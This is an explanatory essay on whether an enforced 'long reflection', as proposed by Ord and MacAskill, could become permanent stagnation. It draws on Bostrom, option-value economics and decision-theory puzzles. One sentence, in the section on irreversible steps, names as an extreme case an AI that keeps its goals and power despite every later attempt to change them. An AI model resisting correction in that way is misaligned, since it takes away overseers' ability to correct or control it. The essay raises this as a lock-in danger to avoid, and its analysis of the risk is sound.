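# The risk that an enforced long reflection becomes permanent stagnation

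## What the long reflection is, and what it would forbid

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or more, in which humanity would avoid irreversible decisions while it works out what kind of future is worth having. It would begin only after humanity had made itself safe from extinction. The idea comes from William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers in the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and effort. MacAskill described it in interviews from 2018 onwards, Ord gave it a central place in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill returned to it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Critics argue that such a long pause might never end. Humanity would then survive but never achieve most of what it could have, an outcome known as permanent stagnation.

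### Ord's three phases

Ord proposes a strategy in which humanity reaches existential security, then goes through the long reflection, and then achieves its potential.

Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord defines existential risk as any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. He does not ask for zero risk, which he thinks impossible, but even a low risk adds up over a long pause. Ord points out that if humanity got the risk down to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. A reflection of 10,000 years would then have only about a 37 percent chance of reaching its end (0.99 to the hundredth power). If the risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never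 suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90 percent. So a very long reflection makes sense only if the risk keeps falling or starts far below 1 percent.

Ord wants the long reflection to reach a final answer to the question of which future would be best, according to a passage from pages 191 and 192 of *The Precipice* reproduced in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea. That might be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. Otherwise, it would be the view people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason can't settle some disputes, Ord would accept the best conciliation between the remaining views. An endnote discusses deals that rival worldviews might make, in which each would get different galaxies.

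Humanity would not have to finish moral philosophy before it moved on, however. Ord asks only that people be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold and potentially irreversible step. Because each step has to meet this standard separately, the reflection need not end all at once, and humanity might be ready for one step long before it was ready for another.

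In a 2018 interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill imagined a world with extinction risk at basically zero and technology far beyond today's. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, and would not try in the meantime to settle the stars or build civilization in one particular direction. He offered this partly because people with conflicting values cannot agree on the purpose of civilization, but might all agree to find out more before anyone decides it.

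### How long it would last

Published estimates of the reflection's length range from centuries to millions of years. In an endnote to his seventh chapter, Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", though he would allow longer for projects such as settling other galaxies. MacAskill's book gives "many centuries". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that MacAskill helped to set up, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and MacAskill repeated that figure in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* episode. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry, which collects several of these estimates, also includes "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai. The longest MacAskill himself has suggested is a million years, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a September 2018 interview.

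MacAskill's figure had thus grown a hundredfold in eight months, and by 2022 it had shrunk again. He was speaking loosely, and it would be unfair to hold him to any one number. But his numbers come from comparing the pause with the length of the future, not from estimating how long the inquiry would take. He likens humanity to a young person who ought to think for a while before choosing a career. If the future lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of thought is like seven hours or so in an eighty-year life, and a million years is like about a month. Nearly any pause looks modest on that scale, so the comparison gives no reason to choose one length over another.

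*For A Deep Reflection* describes a newer, much shorter variant. It says Ord has explained that he did not mean the long reflection as an exact proposal, and it rejects a thousand-year freeze on progress as untenable anyway. It predicts that AI systems will at some point do more of the necessary thinking in a few years than people could do in 1,000, and calls the result a deep reflection. If that is right, much of the worry about duration goes away, but it would still be unclear who decides that the thinking is complete.

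### Why wait at all

The main argument for a long reflection is that people have held mistaken moral views with great confidence, including some who had thought harder about morality than almost anyone alive. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics and ahead of his time on many questions, but defended slavery because he thought that some people could not have good things in life without it. Wiblin and Harris add Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of democracy and international cooperation who also believed that women have no place in civil society and that some races have greater moral worth than others.

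MacAskill infers that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes without noticing. Later generations can correct ordinary mistakes, but the argument for a pause adds a second claim, that some upcoming decisions will be irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that humanity might have taken slavery to the stars if it had gone a few hundred years ago, or segregation if it had gone sixty years ago, and that it might take factory farming if it went today.

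The case for a long reflection also assumes that more thinking would find our moral errors, and the historical evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that such errors exist. MacAskill points to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who argued for women's education and right to vote against the common sense of their day, but he admits that the sample is small. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he called the influence of good moral arguments on people's beliefs a weak force, and described the long reflection as a way of giving that force time to work before anything drastic happens. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far, and therefore doubts that it will. Someone could accept that present-day morality contains grave mistakes and still think that philosophers are unlikely to be the ones who discover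 them.

### What would stop and what would go on

A change is irreversible here if nobody could undo it, or if undoing it would take more resources than anyone would commit. Both authors' main example is the settlement of other star systems. A probe that leaves the solar system at a large fraction of the speed of light soon can't be called back. If it can also copy itself, whoever launched it may end up with resources that nobody else can reach. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill also worries that the laws and the distribution of power among the first settlers could decide who has access to other worlds for a very long time.

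Ord's examples of steps that call for prior reflection include genetically improving human biology and giving people the freedom to take on a wide variety of new biological forms. MacAskill worries that people might hand over the moral question itself to AI. He imagines obedient AI systems that already run the economy, and thinks it would be reckless to tell them to find out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to find. He would rather have the AI systems supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first. The extreme case would be an AI that could keep its goals and its power despite every later attempt to change them.

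The danger in each of these cases is lock-in, an event that greatly narrows the range of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society. MacAskill worries most about the lock-in of values, where one value system or set of value systems persists for an extremely long time. Reason gives the founding of a world government as an example. This is awkward because a world government is also the obvious candidate for enforcing a pause.

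Ord says that life and progress in most areas would continue during the long reflection. He offers the Renaissance as a model, with its several centuries of intellectual work across many fields. MacAskill wants some kinds of change to speed up. He favours political experiments, greater cultural diversity, and the kinds of free speech that help better ideas spread. He also favours fairly free migration, because where people choose to live is some evidence of which societies are better.

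The effect on economic growth is less clear. The EA Forum user Larks argued in 2022 that a ban on leaving for other stars would eventually limit resources, and that later generations could easily read the proposal as hostile to growth in general. Larks grants that this is an interpretation, and it fits badly with Ord's remark about progress in most areas. But it has some support in MacAskill, who writes that faster growth or higher fertility does not show a society to be morally superior, and who does not want such advantages to decide which values win.

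MacAskill's book also contains restrictions unrelated to space, which the usual summary, "do not colonize the galaxy yet", leaves out. He suggests that international norms or laws might have to keep any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law keeps one firm from dominating a market. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power.

### Patience or prohibition

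People could observe a long reflection as a voluntary norm of patience, in the way that scientists sometimes agree not to run a certain experiment. An enforced long reflection would instead ban a class of irreversible actions for as long as the reflection lasts, and uphold the ban against those who want to take them. A norm can survive a few violations if they do limited harm, but a norm against interstellar settlement might not survive even one, because a single successful launch could be irreversible. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that the incentives work against patience. If the first group to leave stands to gain a galaxy, patience is a sacrifice for everyone who practises it, and a greater one if they suspect that somebody else will leave first.

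Ord accepts limited, constitutional enforcement but leaves mostly open how it would apply to the long reflection. He treats humanity as if it were a single agent and asks what all humans would do if they were well enough coordinated, which doesn't account for anyone who refuses. He is more definite about existential security. There he wants the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future, and he warns that a single world state might raise the risk through totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. That passage is about preventing catastrophe, though, not about stopping a peaceful party of settlers. For choices that would close off many others, Ord suggests softer devices, such as delaying the power to make them or requiring a large supermajority, as many constitutions do. Someone would still have to enforce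 a supermajority rule against a majority that fell short of the threshold.

MacAskill calls the long reflection an ideal and writes about much of it in the conditional, but he is more explicit than Ord about the need for rules. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He also says that an entirely laissez-faire approach would not work, because the ideologies best at gaining military power would suppress the rest. Hanson concludes that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. This goes beyond the passages he quotes, in which MacAskill discusses norms, laws and institutions but not a central power. Still, Hanson has a point, because a large country that wanted to exceed its population limit would give way only to a stronger power. MacAskill has since proposed a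 different goal, viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future and may not need a general halt.

On the fairest reading, neither of them set out to design an enforced pause, but the proposal becomes one as soon as some people decline to wait.

### The critics' charges

Stocker objected to the order of the phases. He argued that humanity might need a global government or one dominant power to bring the risk of nuclear war close to zero, but the reflection was supposed to come before any decision of that size. The EA Forum entry presents this as the standard criticism. Hanson argued in 2021 that a ban on irreversible change would have to reach much further into ordinary life than a ban on nuclear war, because small everyday changes add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Larks argued that people in war, trade and engineering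 suffer consequences when they misunderstand the world, and that a society without those pressures might reason worse, however much time it had.

Three objections in this literature bear directly on stagnation. The long reflection has no stopping rule, meaning a condition stated in advance that would end it. Ord does not say how to measure whether we are "sufficiently confident," and *Reading List Preview* asks how anyone could ever know that the process was complete.

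Critics also charge that a pause favours the status quo and whoever is already in power. The arrangements in place at the start remain while people disagree, and those with the most to lose from a change have a reason to go on disagreeing. *Reading List Preview* raises the danger that people who reflect may also have little sympathy for the views of those who do not. Stocker uses MacAskill's own example to argue that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend the society that gives them the leisure to philosophize.

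The remaining objection is that a rule people adopt as a temporary safeguard becomes customary, and then becomes what they think is right. Stocker suspects that a civilization able to spend 10,000 years on philosophy would not want to stop. Hanson expects that people who grow up in a static world of discussion would come to think such a world proper and even ideal. He also sees a real possibility that the reflection would last forever if any small group could veto ending it.

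## When a pause counts as permanent stagnation

The usual definition of permanent stagnation comes from two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He was thinking mostly of tyrannies and ruined civilizations, so his definition needs some adjustment to fit the long reflection, in which 10 billion people would be debating ethics.

### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a risk existential if a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls one class of these outcomes "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity can never develop beyond its present form. One example is a misguided world government that stops technological progress. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might dominate the world and use surveillance or mind control to protect itself from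 revolt. Bostrom adds that progress may stop even without a world government, since it has stalled or reversed in many places for long periods. But he does not count a stifling era as existential if it passes, even if it covers the whole world.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) describes permanent stagnation as a class of existential risk in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels. Civilization might collapse and never recover, collapse and rebuild repeatedly, or plateau well short of maturity, perhaps because a stable global regime blocks further change. A long reflection that never ended would most resemble the plateau.

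However, a civilization can be mature in Bostrom's sense without using its technologies, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly if it decided to. A society that could launch self-replicating probes next year, but debates forever whether it should, might well be mature. Bostrom would then have to classify it as a "flawed realization" rather than permanent stagnation, and specifically as an "unconsummated realization", in which humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use.

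Critics of the long reflection fear both outcomes, so it makes sense to use the broader meaning of permanent stagnation, a failure to achieve most of what humanity could have. This meaning is harder to apply because it requires a value judgement. Bostrom points out that his own definition of permanent stagnation is purely descriptive, while flawed realization is partly a matter of value. An observer could in principle check whether a civilization has mature technology, but whether it is achieving most of what it could depends on what is worth achieving, which people are supposed to work out during the long reflection. They could therefore disagree, while it was still under way, about whether it had already gone wrong.

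### Four kinds of pause

A reflection that lasts a million years and ends in a decision to settle the galaxy isn't stagnation in either sense, and Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" next to the time available. The people alive at the start might disagree. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom considers the view that a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible. On that view, without life extension or widespread cryonics, a delay of eighty years would be an existential disaster. He leaves the question open. Humanity would also need to keep its extinction risk to about one in 95,000 per century to have a 90 percent chance of surviving a million years.

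Suppose the reflection concludes that humanity should stay on one planet with roughly its present technology. This is permanent stagnation by Bostrom's 2013 definition, whatever the reasons for it. But he also says that existential catastrophes aren't bad by definition, so he could classify the outcome as stagnation and still approve of it. Under the broader meaning, the classification depends on whether the conclusion is right. Humanity has succeeded if staying put really is best. Otherwise it has made the kind of mistake that Bostrom illustrates with a genie who grants humanity any future it wishes for, since everyone might agree on the wish and still choose badly. A society that kept re-examining its reasons for staying put would at least have a chance of noticing such a mistake.

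A reflection might also continue because people keep renewing the ban out of habit, without humanity ever deciding to stay as it is. Inertia alone seems unlikely to last forever, though. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the more likely it is that a plateau will break, either upwards to maturity or downwards to collapse. If the chance that somebody ends the pause were only one in a thousand each century, the pause would last 100,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million years would be about one in 22,000. To become permanent, it would need something that pushed the chance of ending it towards zero and kept it there. Neglect probably wouldn't do this, but an institution or custom that grew stronger with age might.

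The hardest case to classify is a pause that people could end on any day but never do. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long run, MacAskill notes a similar problem with the word "lock-in". The word suggests a state nobody can escape, yet in some of the cases he considers central, the people in power could change their views and alter society but won't. The best definition he knows, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, avoids this problem because it requires only a much smaller range of likely outcomes. A pause could meet that condition even if everyone had the power to end it.

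Bostrom's 2013 paper first defines existential risk in terms of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and later in terms of a permanent failure to realize it. A pause that people could end tomorrow doesn't destroy that potential, at least for a very long time. Since Ord also defines existential risk by the destruction of potential, he might have to say that such a pause is not an existential catastrophe. The "failure" wording works better here, because a civilization that never uses its potential gets no more out of it than one that has lost it. But under that wording, nobody can observe that stagnation is permanent while it is happening, and people can only estimate how likely the pause is to end.

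### Why anyone would want to stop

At the end of *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker suspects that people would not want to stop reflecting, and suggests that the reflection could be an end in itself.

For total utilitarians, an endless reflection would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, could support about 10²³ biological humans. MacAskill's 10 billion debaters are one ten-trillionth of that. Bostrom says the result also holds for non-utilitarians who value flourishing, relationships, noble character or beauty, as long as they accept that value adds up across people and does not count for less because it comes later, though even these conditions can be relaxed slightly.

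Permanent stagnation is easier to accept on person-affecting views. On these views, we have obligations to people who exist or will exist, so nobody wrongs the settlers who never come into being. An endless reflection would then be bad only if it made the reflectors' own lives worse. It might, since Bostrom argues that such views give people a reason to want advanced technology while they are still alive to benefit. But this objection is about what people miss in their own lifetimes, so it applies equally to a 200-year pause. The philosopher James Lenman holds that it hardly matters when humanity goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon. Anyone who agrees would presumably see little to regret if humanity spent the rest of Earth's habitable period, perhaps a billion years, in peaceful reflection.

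It is less clear whether Robert Adams, another philosopher whom Bostrom discusses, would count a permanent reflection as stagnation. Adams values the human future as a network of shared projects, among them "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding". A permanent reflection would serve those quests very well. But his projects also include a more just and peaceful society and the growth of artistic traditions. These could flourish if the pause banned only a few drastic steps, but they would do much worse if Hanson is right that the ban would have to restrict much of ordinary life.

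Stocker also quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who wrote that an infinitely remote goal is a deception. Herzen thought a goal has to be closer, such as the labourer's wage or pleasure in the work itself. Stocker uses this to object to the sacrifices that a long reflection would require of 500 generations. If the reflection never ended, the objection would apply only to participants who put up with the restrictions for the sake of a better future, because they would have made their sacrifice for nothing. Those who enjoyed the inquiry for its own sake would have had their reward.

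People who love inquiry can continue it after the ban ends, and a larger civilization could do far more philosophy than 10 billion people on one planet. So the value of reflection isn't by itself a reason to want the pause to last, unless one thinks that settling other stars, or some other irreversible step, would spoil the inquiry.

### What delay costs

Waiting loses an enormous amount of potential value, but only a very small fraction of the total. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential human lives.

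Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* how much of the reachable universe is lost to delay. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth. About three are lost each year, out of some 20 billion now within reach. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, a figure also given in *The Precipice* (Ord 2020). At that rate, humanity would lose about 0.0002 percent of the reachable universe in a pause of 10,000 years, 0.02 percent in a million years, 1 percent in 50 million years, and 20 percent in a billion years. These figures are based on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they may not hold if the expansion turns out not to accelerate.

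Ord sees no reason to rush, because he says that improving what civilization achieves in each galaxy by one part in five billion would make up for a year's delay. By the same reasoning, a 10,000-year reflection would have to improve the future by only two parts in a million to be worthwhile.

Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, where he wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This comparison is normally a reason for caution, but it can also count against a pause, because permanent stagnation is itself an existential risk. If stagnation is worth nothing, then on Ord's figures a 1 percent chance that the pause never ends is as bad as a delay of 50 million years. The 10,000-year delay itself is only as bad as a 1 in 500,000 chance that the pause never ends. An entry also titled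 *Astronomical waste* points out that writers who use the phrase typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, not the loss from delay, which is far smaller in the case of the long reflection.

Delay could also raise the risk of extinction, which may well matter more than the loss of galaxies. Bostrom notes that once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on a single planet can't wipe it out. A ban on leaving the solar system would delay part of that protection. If the ban raised the risk of extinction by more than one in fifty million per century, the expected loss would be greater than the loss from receding galaxies.

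### How large a risk of never ending would be acceptable

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much risk of permanent stagnation a reflection could justify. Let the future be worth 1 if humanity goes ahead without reflecting. A reflection that ends raises this by a fraction g, to 1 + g. With probability s the reflection never ends, and the future is then worth nothing. The expected value of reflecting is (1 − s)(1 + g), which is greater than 1 only if

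s < g / (1 + g).

If reflection would make the future 10 percent better, it is worth a risk of permanent stagnation of up to about 9 percent. If it would double the future's value, it is worth a risk of up to 50 percent. The length of the pause hardly matters, since losing the galaxies that would move out of reach in a million years lowers the 9 percent limit by about two hundredths of a percentage point.

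The limit on s rises if stagnation has some worth. If an endless reflection is worth w, where going ahead without reflecting is worth 1, the condition becomes s < g / (1 + g − w) for any w below 1.

| Gain from reflection (g) | Stagnation worth nothing | Stagnation worth half | Stagnation worth nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 17 percent | 50 percent |
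| 100 percent | 50 percent | 67 percent | 91 percent |
| 900 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |

Someone who thinks an endless reflection is at least as good as going ahead unprepared should accept any risk of it. If the pause became a tyranny worse than no future at all, w, the value of permanent stagnation, would be negative. With w at −1, a reflection expected to bring a 10 percent gain would justify a risk of up to just under 5 percent. The column where stagnation is worth nothing applies to total utilitarians, who think that 10 billion people on one planet are a negligible part of what could exist.

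The gain is probably the larger source of disagreement, and nobody has a good estimate of it. MacAskill writes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that different futures under human direction probably vary dramatically in value. If humanity would otherwise settle for a tenth of what it could have had, and reflection would secure the whole, then g is 9 and reflection breaks even at a 90 percent risk of permanent stagnation. Someone who shares Hanson's doubt that deliberation changes values much would put g near zero and should accept hardly any risk. The gain must also be averaged over all the reflections that end, including those that end without an answer. A one in ten chance of doubling the value of the future, with no change otherwise, is a gain of only 10 percent.

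In the model, the risk that a pause never ends is fixed, but the people who design the pause could reduce it. Cutting that risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would be worth about as much as avoiding a delay of 200 million years.

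## The case for waiting, and why it does not say when to stop

The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo certain choices, such as the launch of self-replicating probes.
2. People today may be wrong about which option is best.
3. If they wait, they or their descendants will learn more about it.
4. Waiting keeps the choice open and costs little.

It seems to follow that they should wait. MacAskill made roughly this argument in 2018, when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people who take moral uncertainty seriously should put a lot of weight on "moral option value". Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. But none of the premises includes a date, so if they are still true in a hundred years, they will still support waiting.

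### Option value in economics

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analyzes the decision to develop a wilderness when the development is irreversible and the wilderness's future value is uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the result using the example of a forest that a government might clear for farming.

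The government can clear the forest now, commit to preserving it forever, or keep it for one period and then decide. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of genetic information in its species, preserving it is worth 320. If not, preserving it is worth only 60. Clearing it after one period is worth 140 either way. Suppose the odds are even and clearing the forest now is worth 200. Preserving it forever is worth 190 on average, so an analyst who ignored the chance to learn would recommend clearing it now. But a government that waits can find out how valuable the forest is, then preserve it if it is very valuable and clear it if not, which is worth 230 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than the best immediate commitment. Economists call this gain quasi-option value because "option value" already had another meaning.

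Delay brings this gain only if uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present. The gain does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example only compares averages. The OECD chapter concludes that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, the option value cannot exceed the value of the information. Some of the paper's conclusions need modifying when people can develop part of the land. This may matter here because humanity could settle a few star systems and leave the rest alone.

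Option value can be large or small, depending on the case. A 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, as described by the OECD, found that it justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa and found that the price they put on losing a year's chance to learn was more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither study has much bearing on moral learning over centuries.

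In the forest example, all the extra value of waiting comes from the possibility that the government will later clear the forest. A government that would preserve it whatever it learned gets 190 from waiting, the same as from committing to preserve it forever. So option value can't justify a pause that never ends, because people gain nothing from keeping an option they will never use. The example also has only two periods. The government learns what the forest is worth at the start of the second period and has to choose then. Nobody knows when the long reflection would produce its answer, and nobody would have to choose when it did.

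### How long it pays to wait

Another illustrative example, this one with many periods, shows what determines how long to wait. Suppose an irreversible choice is worth +100 if right and −100 if wrong, and the chance of error, e, starts at 40 percent and halves with each century of reflection. On average, the choice is then worth 100(1 − e) − 100e, or 100 − 200e.

Acting immediately is worth 20. After one century the chance of error is 20 percent and acting is worth 60, so the first century of waiting adds 40. The next four centuries add 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. The nth century adds 80 divided by 2 to the power n, and people should keep waiting as long as that gain is larger than the loss from a century of delay.

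If they lose 4 for each century of delay, they should stop after four centuries, because the fourth adds 5 and the fifth would add only 2.5. If the only loss is from galaxies moving out of reach, at Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year, they lose 0.000002 per century on this scale and should stop after 25 centuries, when the chance of error is about one in 84 million. If they lose nothing by delaying, every further century adds something and they never have a reason to stop.

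MacAskill told Wiblin that for a civilization with billions of years ahead of it, 10,000 years is "absolutely nothing". Taken literally, this means that nothing is lost by waiting, so the reflection would never end. He presumably meant only that the loss from waiting is very small, and even a very small loss gives the reflection an end if people learn quickly. Reducing the loss from 4 to 0.000002, a factor of two million, extends the wait by only 21 centuries, because each halving adds about one century.

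But the case for waiting gives people hardly any reason to stop on time. If they reflected for 10,000 years when they should have stopped after 2,500, they would lose 0.00015 out of a possible 100. Even if they reflected for a million years, they would lose only 0.02. A generation that fully understood this might still see no urgent reason to end the pause in its own lifetime.

### If learning is slow

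The assumption that the chance of error halves every century is generous, and the length of the wait depends a good deal on it. The table shows how many centuries people should wait under four assumptions about learning, each starting from a 40 percent chance of error.

| How the chance of error falls | Delay costs 4 per century | Delay costs 0.000002 per century | Delay costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
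| Halves every century | 4 | 25 | No end |
| To a half, a third, a quarter of 40 percent, and so on | 3 or 4 | 6,324 | No end |
| By a hundredth of itself every century | 0 | 1,284 | No end |
| Never | 0 | 0 | No reason to wait or to stop |

When each year of delay loses a lot of value, people should stop after about four centuries whether the chance of error falls as in the first row or the second, because most of the learning that justifies the delay happens early. When each year loses almost nothing, the same two assumptions give 2,500 years and about 632,000 years. The answer then depends on how fast people would still be learning thousands of years from now, which nobody can estimate. This may partly explain why the published estimates of the reflection's length differ so much.

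The reflectors themselves might not know how fast they were learning. Suppose that the chance of error has been stuck at 10 percent for some time, and that a breakthrough would remove it. The breakthrough would be worth 20. If each century of delay loses 0.000002, waiting another century makes sense as long as the chance of a breakthrough in that century is better than one in ten million. Very few people would be that sure that philosophy had nothing left to discover.

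A long run of failure is evidence that no breakthrough is coming, and the decision to continue should take that into account. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do this. After n centuries without a breakthrough, it puts the chance of one in the next century at 1 in n + 2. If the loss from delay is 4 per century, people who follow this rule have no reason to continue after three centuries without a breakthrough. If the loss is 0.000002, they should give up after ten million such centuries, or a billion years, which is about as long as the Earth is likely to remain habitable. The rule can be disputed, but only a very different one would reduce a billion years to anything like the lengths Ord and MacAskill have in mind.

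So far the only drawbacks of waiting have been the loss of galaxies and an arbitrary figure of 4. A more serious drawback is the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Suppose that this chance is one in a thousand each century, and that a permanent pause is worth nothing. In the case where the chance of error halves every century, people should then stop after nine centuries instead of 25. If the chance of a permanent pause is one in a hundred, they should stop after six. The reflectors who are stuck at 10 percent and follow Laplace's rule should give up after about 25,000 years instead of a billion. The danger of permanent stagnation therefore gives the reflectors a practical reason to stop, but only if they take it into account, and people who had come to like the pause might not think of it as a danger.

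### EverBetter Wine

In his 1983 paper "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", the philosopher John Pollock described a case in which each extra day of waiting does no harm. An ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but his EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes his question of when we should drink it. On any given day, an immortal owner does better to wait, because the wine will be better tomorrow. But an owner who always waits never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

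Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a harsher, related puzzle. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. He accepts, and as that day ends God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each offer looks good, so he accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. The three philosophers argue that he judged each offer on its own, although his outcome depends on all the offers he accepts, and that he should have considered how he would respond to later ones.

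That still doesn't settle when he should stop. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that some cases have no best option, because for every option there is a better one. But if there is a limit on how good the outcome can get, they suggest that someone could pick a very large number and come close to the limit. The worked example has such a limit, at 100, and after ten centuries the choice is already worth 99.92. So even if delay did no harm, people who fixed a wait of ten centuries in advance and kept to it would lose almost nothing.

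A plan to stop after ten centuries would be hard to keep. When the time was up, waiting another century would add about 0.04 without losing anything, so people who were free to reconsider would have a reason to continue. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people who can't bind themselves may come to ruin through a series of rational choices.

They illustrate this with Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Each piece has its own adviser, who sits in a separate cubicle and cares only about Eve. Whatever the others do, each adviser helps her more by recommending the piece, so they all recommend it and she has to leave.

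Successive generations are in a similar position to the advisers, except that a single generation can end the pause, while a single adviser can't save Eve by refusing a piece. If a generation is confident that a later one will end the pause at a sensible time, it can wait. If it expects every later generation to renew the pause, it should end it now, even though the reflection is unfinished. The danger is that each generation might reasonably expect the next one to end the pause.

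The argument does not require an infinite pause, so it still applies even though the Earth won't stay habitable forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a finite case of Warren Quinn's, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Every week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up. If he always does, he ends up in pain so severe that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

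The reflectors need not have the inconsistent preferences of the man in Quinn's example. They could add up the galaxies lost so far and weigh the total against what they still hoped to learn. They would be in his position only if each generation treated its own century's loss as too small to count, which is easier if they have heard that 10,000 years is nothing.

### What is lost by waiting

Waiting does not always keep the choice open. In the forest example, a government that waits and later decides it should have cleared the forest at once has lost only one period's crops. The OECD contrasts this with climate change, where postponing action avoids an irreversible expense but allows irreversible warming. An analyst then has to weigh one irreversible loss against another, so irreversibility alone no longer favours delay.

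The most obvious irreversible loss from the long reflection is the death of people whom a forbidden technology might have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this point about AI far more capable than people. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. At that rate, about 6 billion people would die in each century of a pause.

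These deaths count against the pause only if it bans something that would have prevented them. Ord expects progress to continue in most areas, which presumably includes most of medicine. But he thinks humanity should reflect before it genetically improves its own biology, and that might rule out some of the more ambitious ways of extending life. As a compromise, a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggests that people could aim to live about 10,000 years and use the time to decide whether they want to live a million. They could then live to see the result of the reflection, and the objection from deaths would be much weaker.

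Even Bostrom's argument leaves room for a pause. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan in many of the settings he models is to move quickly until AI matches human ability, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who gives heavy weight to people alive today can therefore accept the option-value case for waiting, but only for a brief pause when there is most to learn.

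### Ordinary change

Hanson's objection about everyday change is more fundamental, because he doubts that people could wait in the required sense at all. He argued on Overcoming Bias that small changes add up to irreversible ones because many of today's choices are correlated across people, over time, and with what people expect and want. He thinks such irreversible change is quite common.

Car-dependent suburbs are a plausible example, though not one of his. Some households bought cars, shops and employers moved to where those households could drive, and then other households needed cars too. No one decided that a whole country should live this way. Two generations later, people could in principle rebuild the old towns, but almost nobody would pay for it. This history contained no single irreversible act that anyone could have forbidden.

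If a change counts as irreversible whenever undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay, then the growth of suburbs counts, and so does much of social history. A ban on irreversible change would have to restrict where people live, what they buy and how they bring up their children. Hanson adds that stopping all such changes, except those needed for philosophical discussion, would itself change society enormously, including people's attitudes to change. On this view, people cannot keep every option open by waiting, because centuries of holding still would also take a society far in one particular direction.

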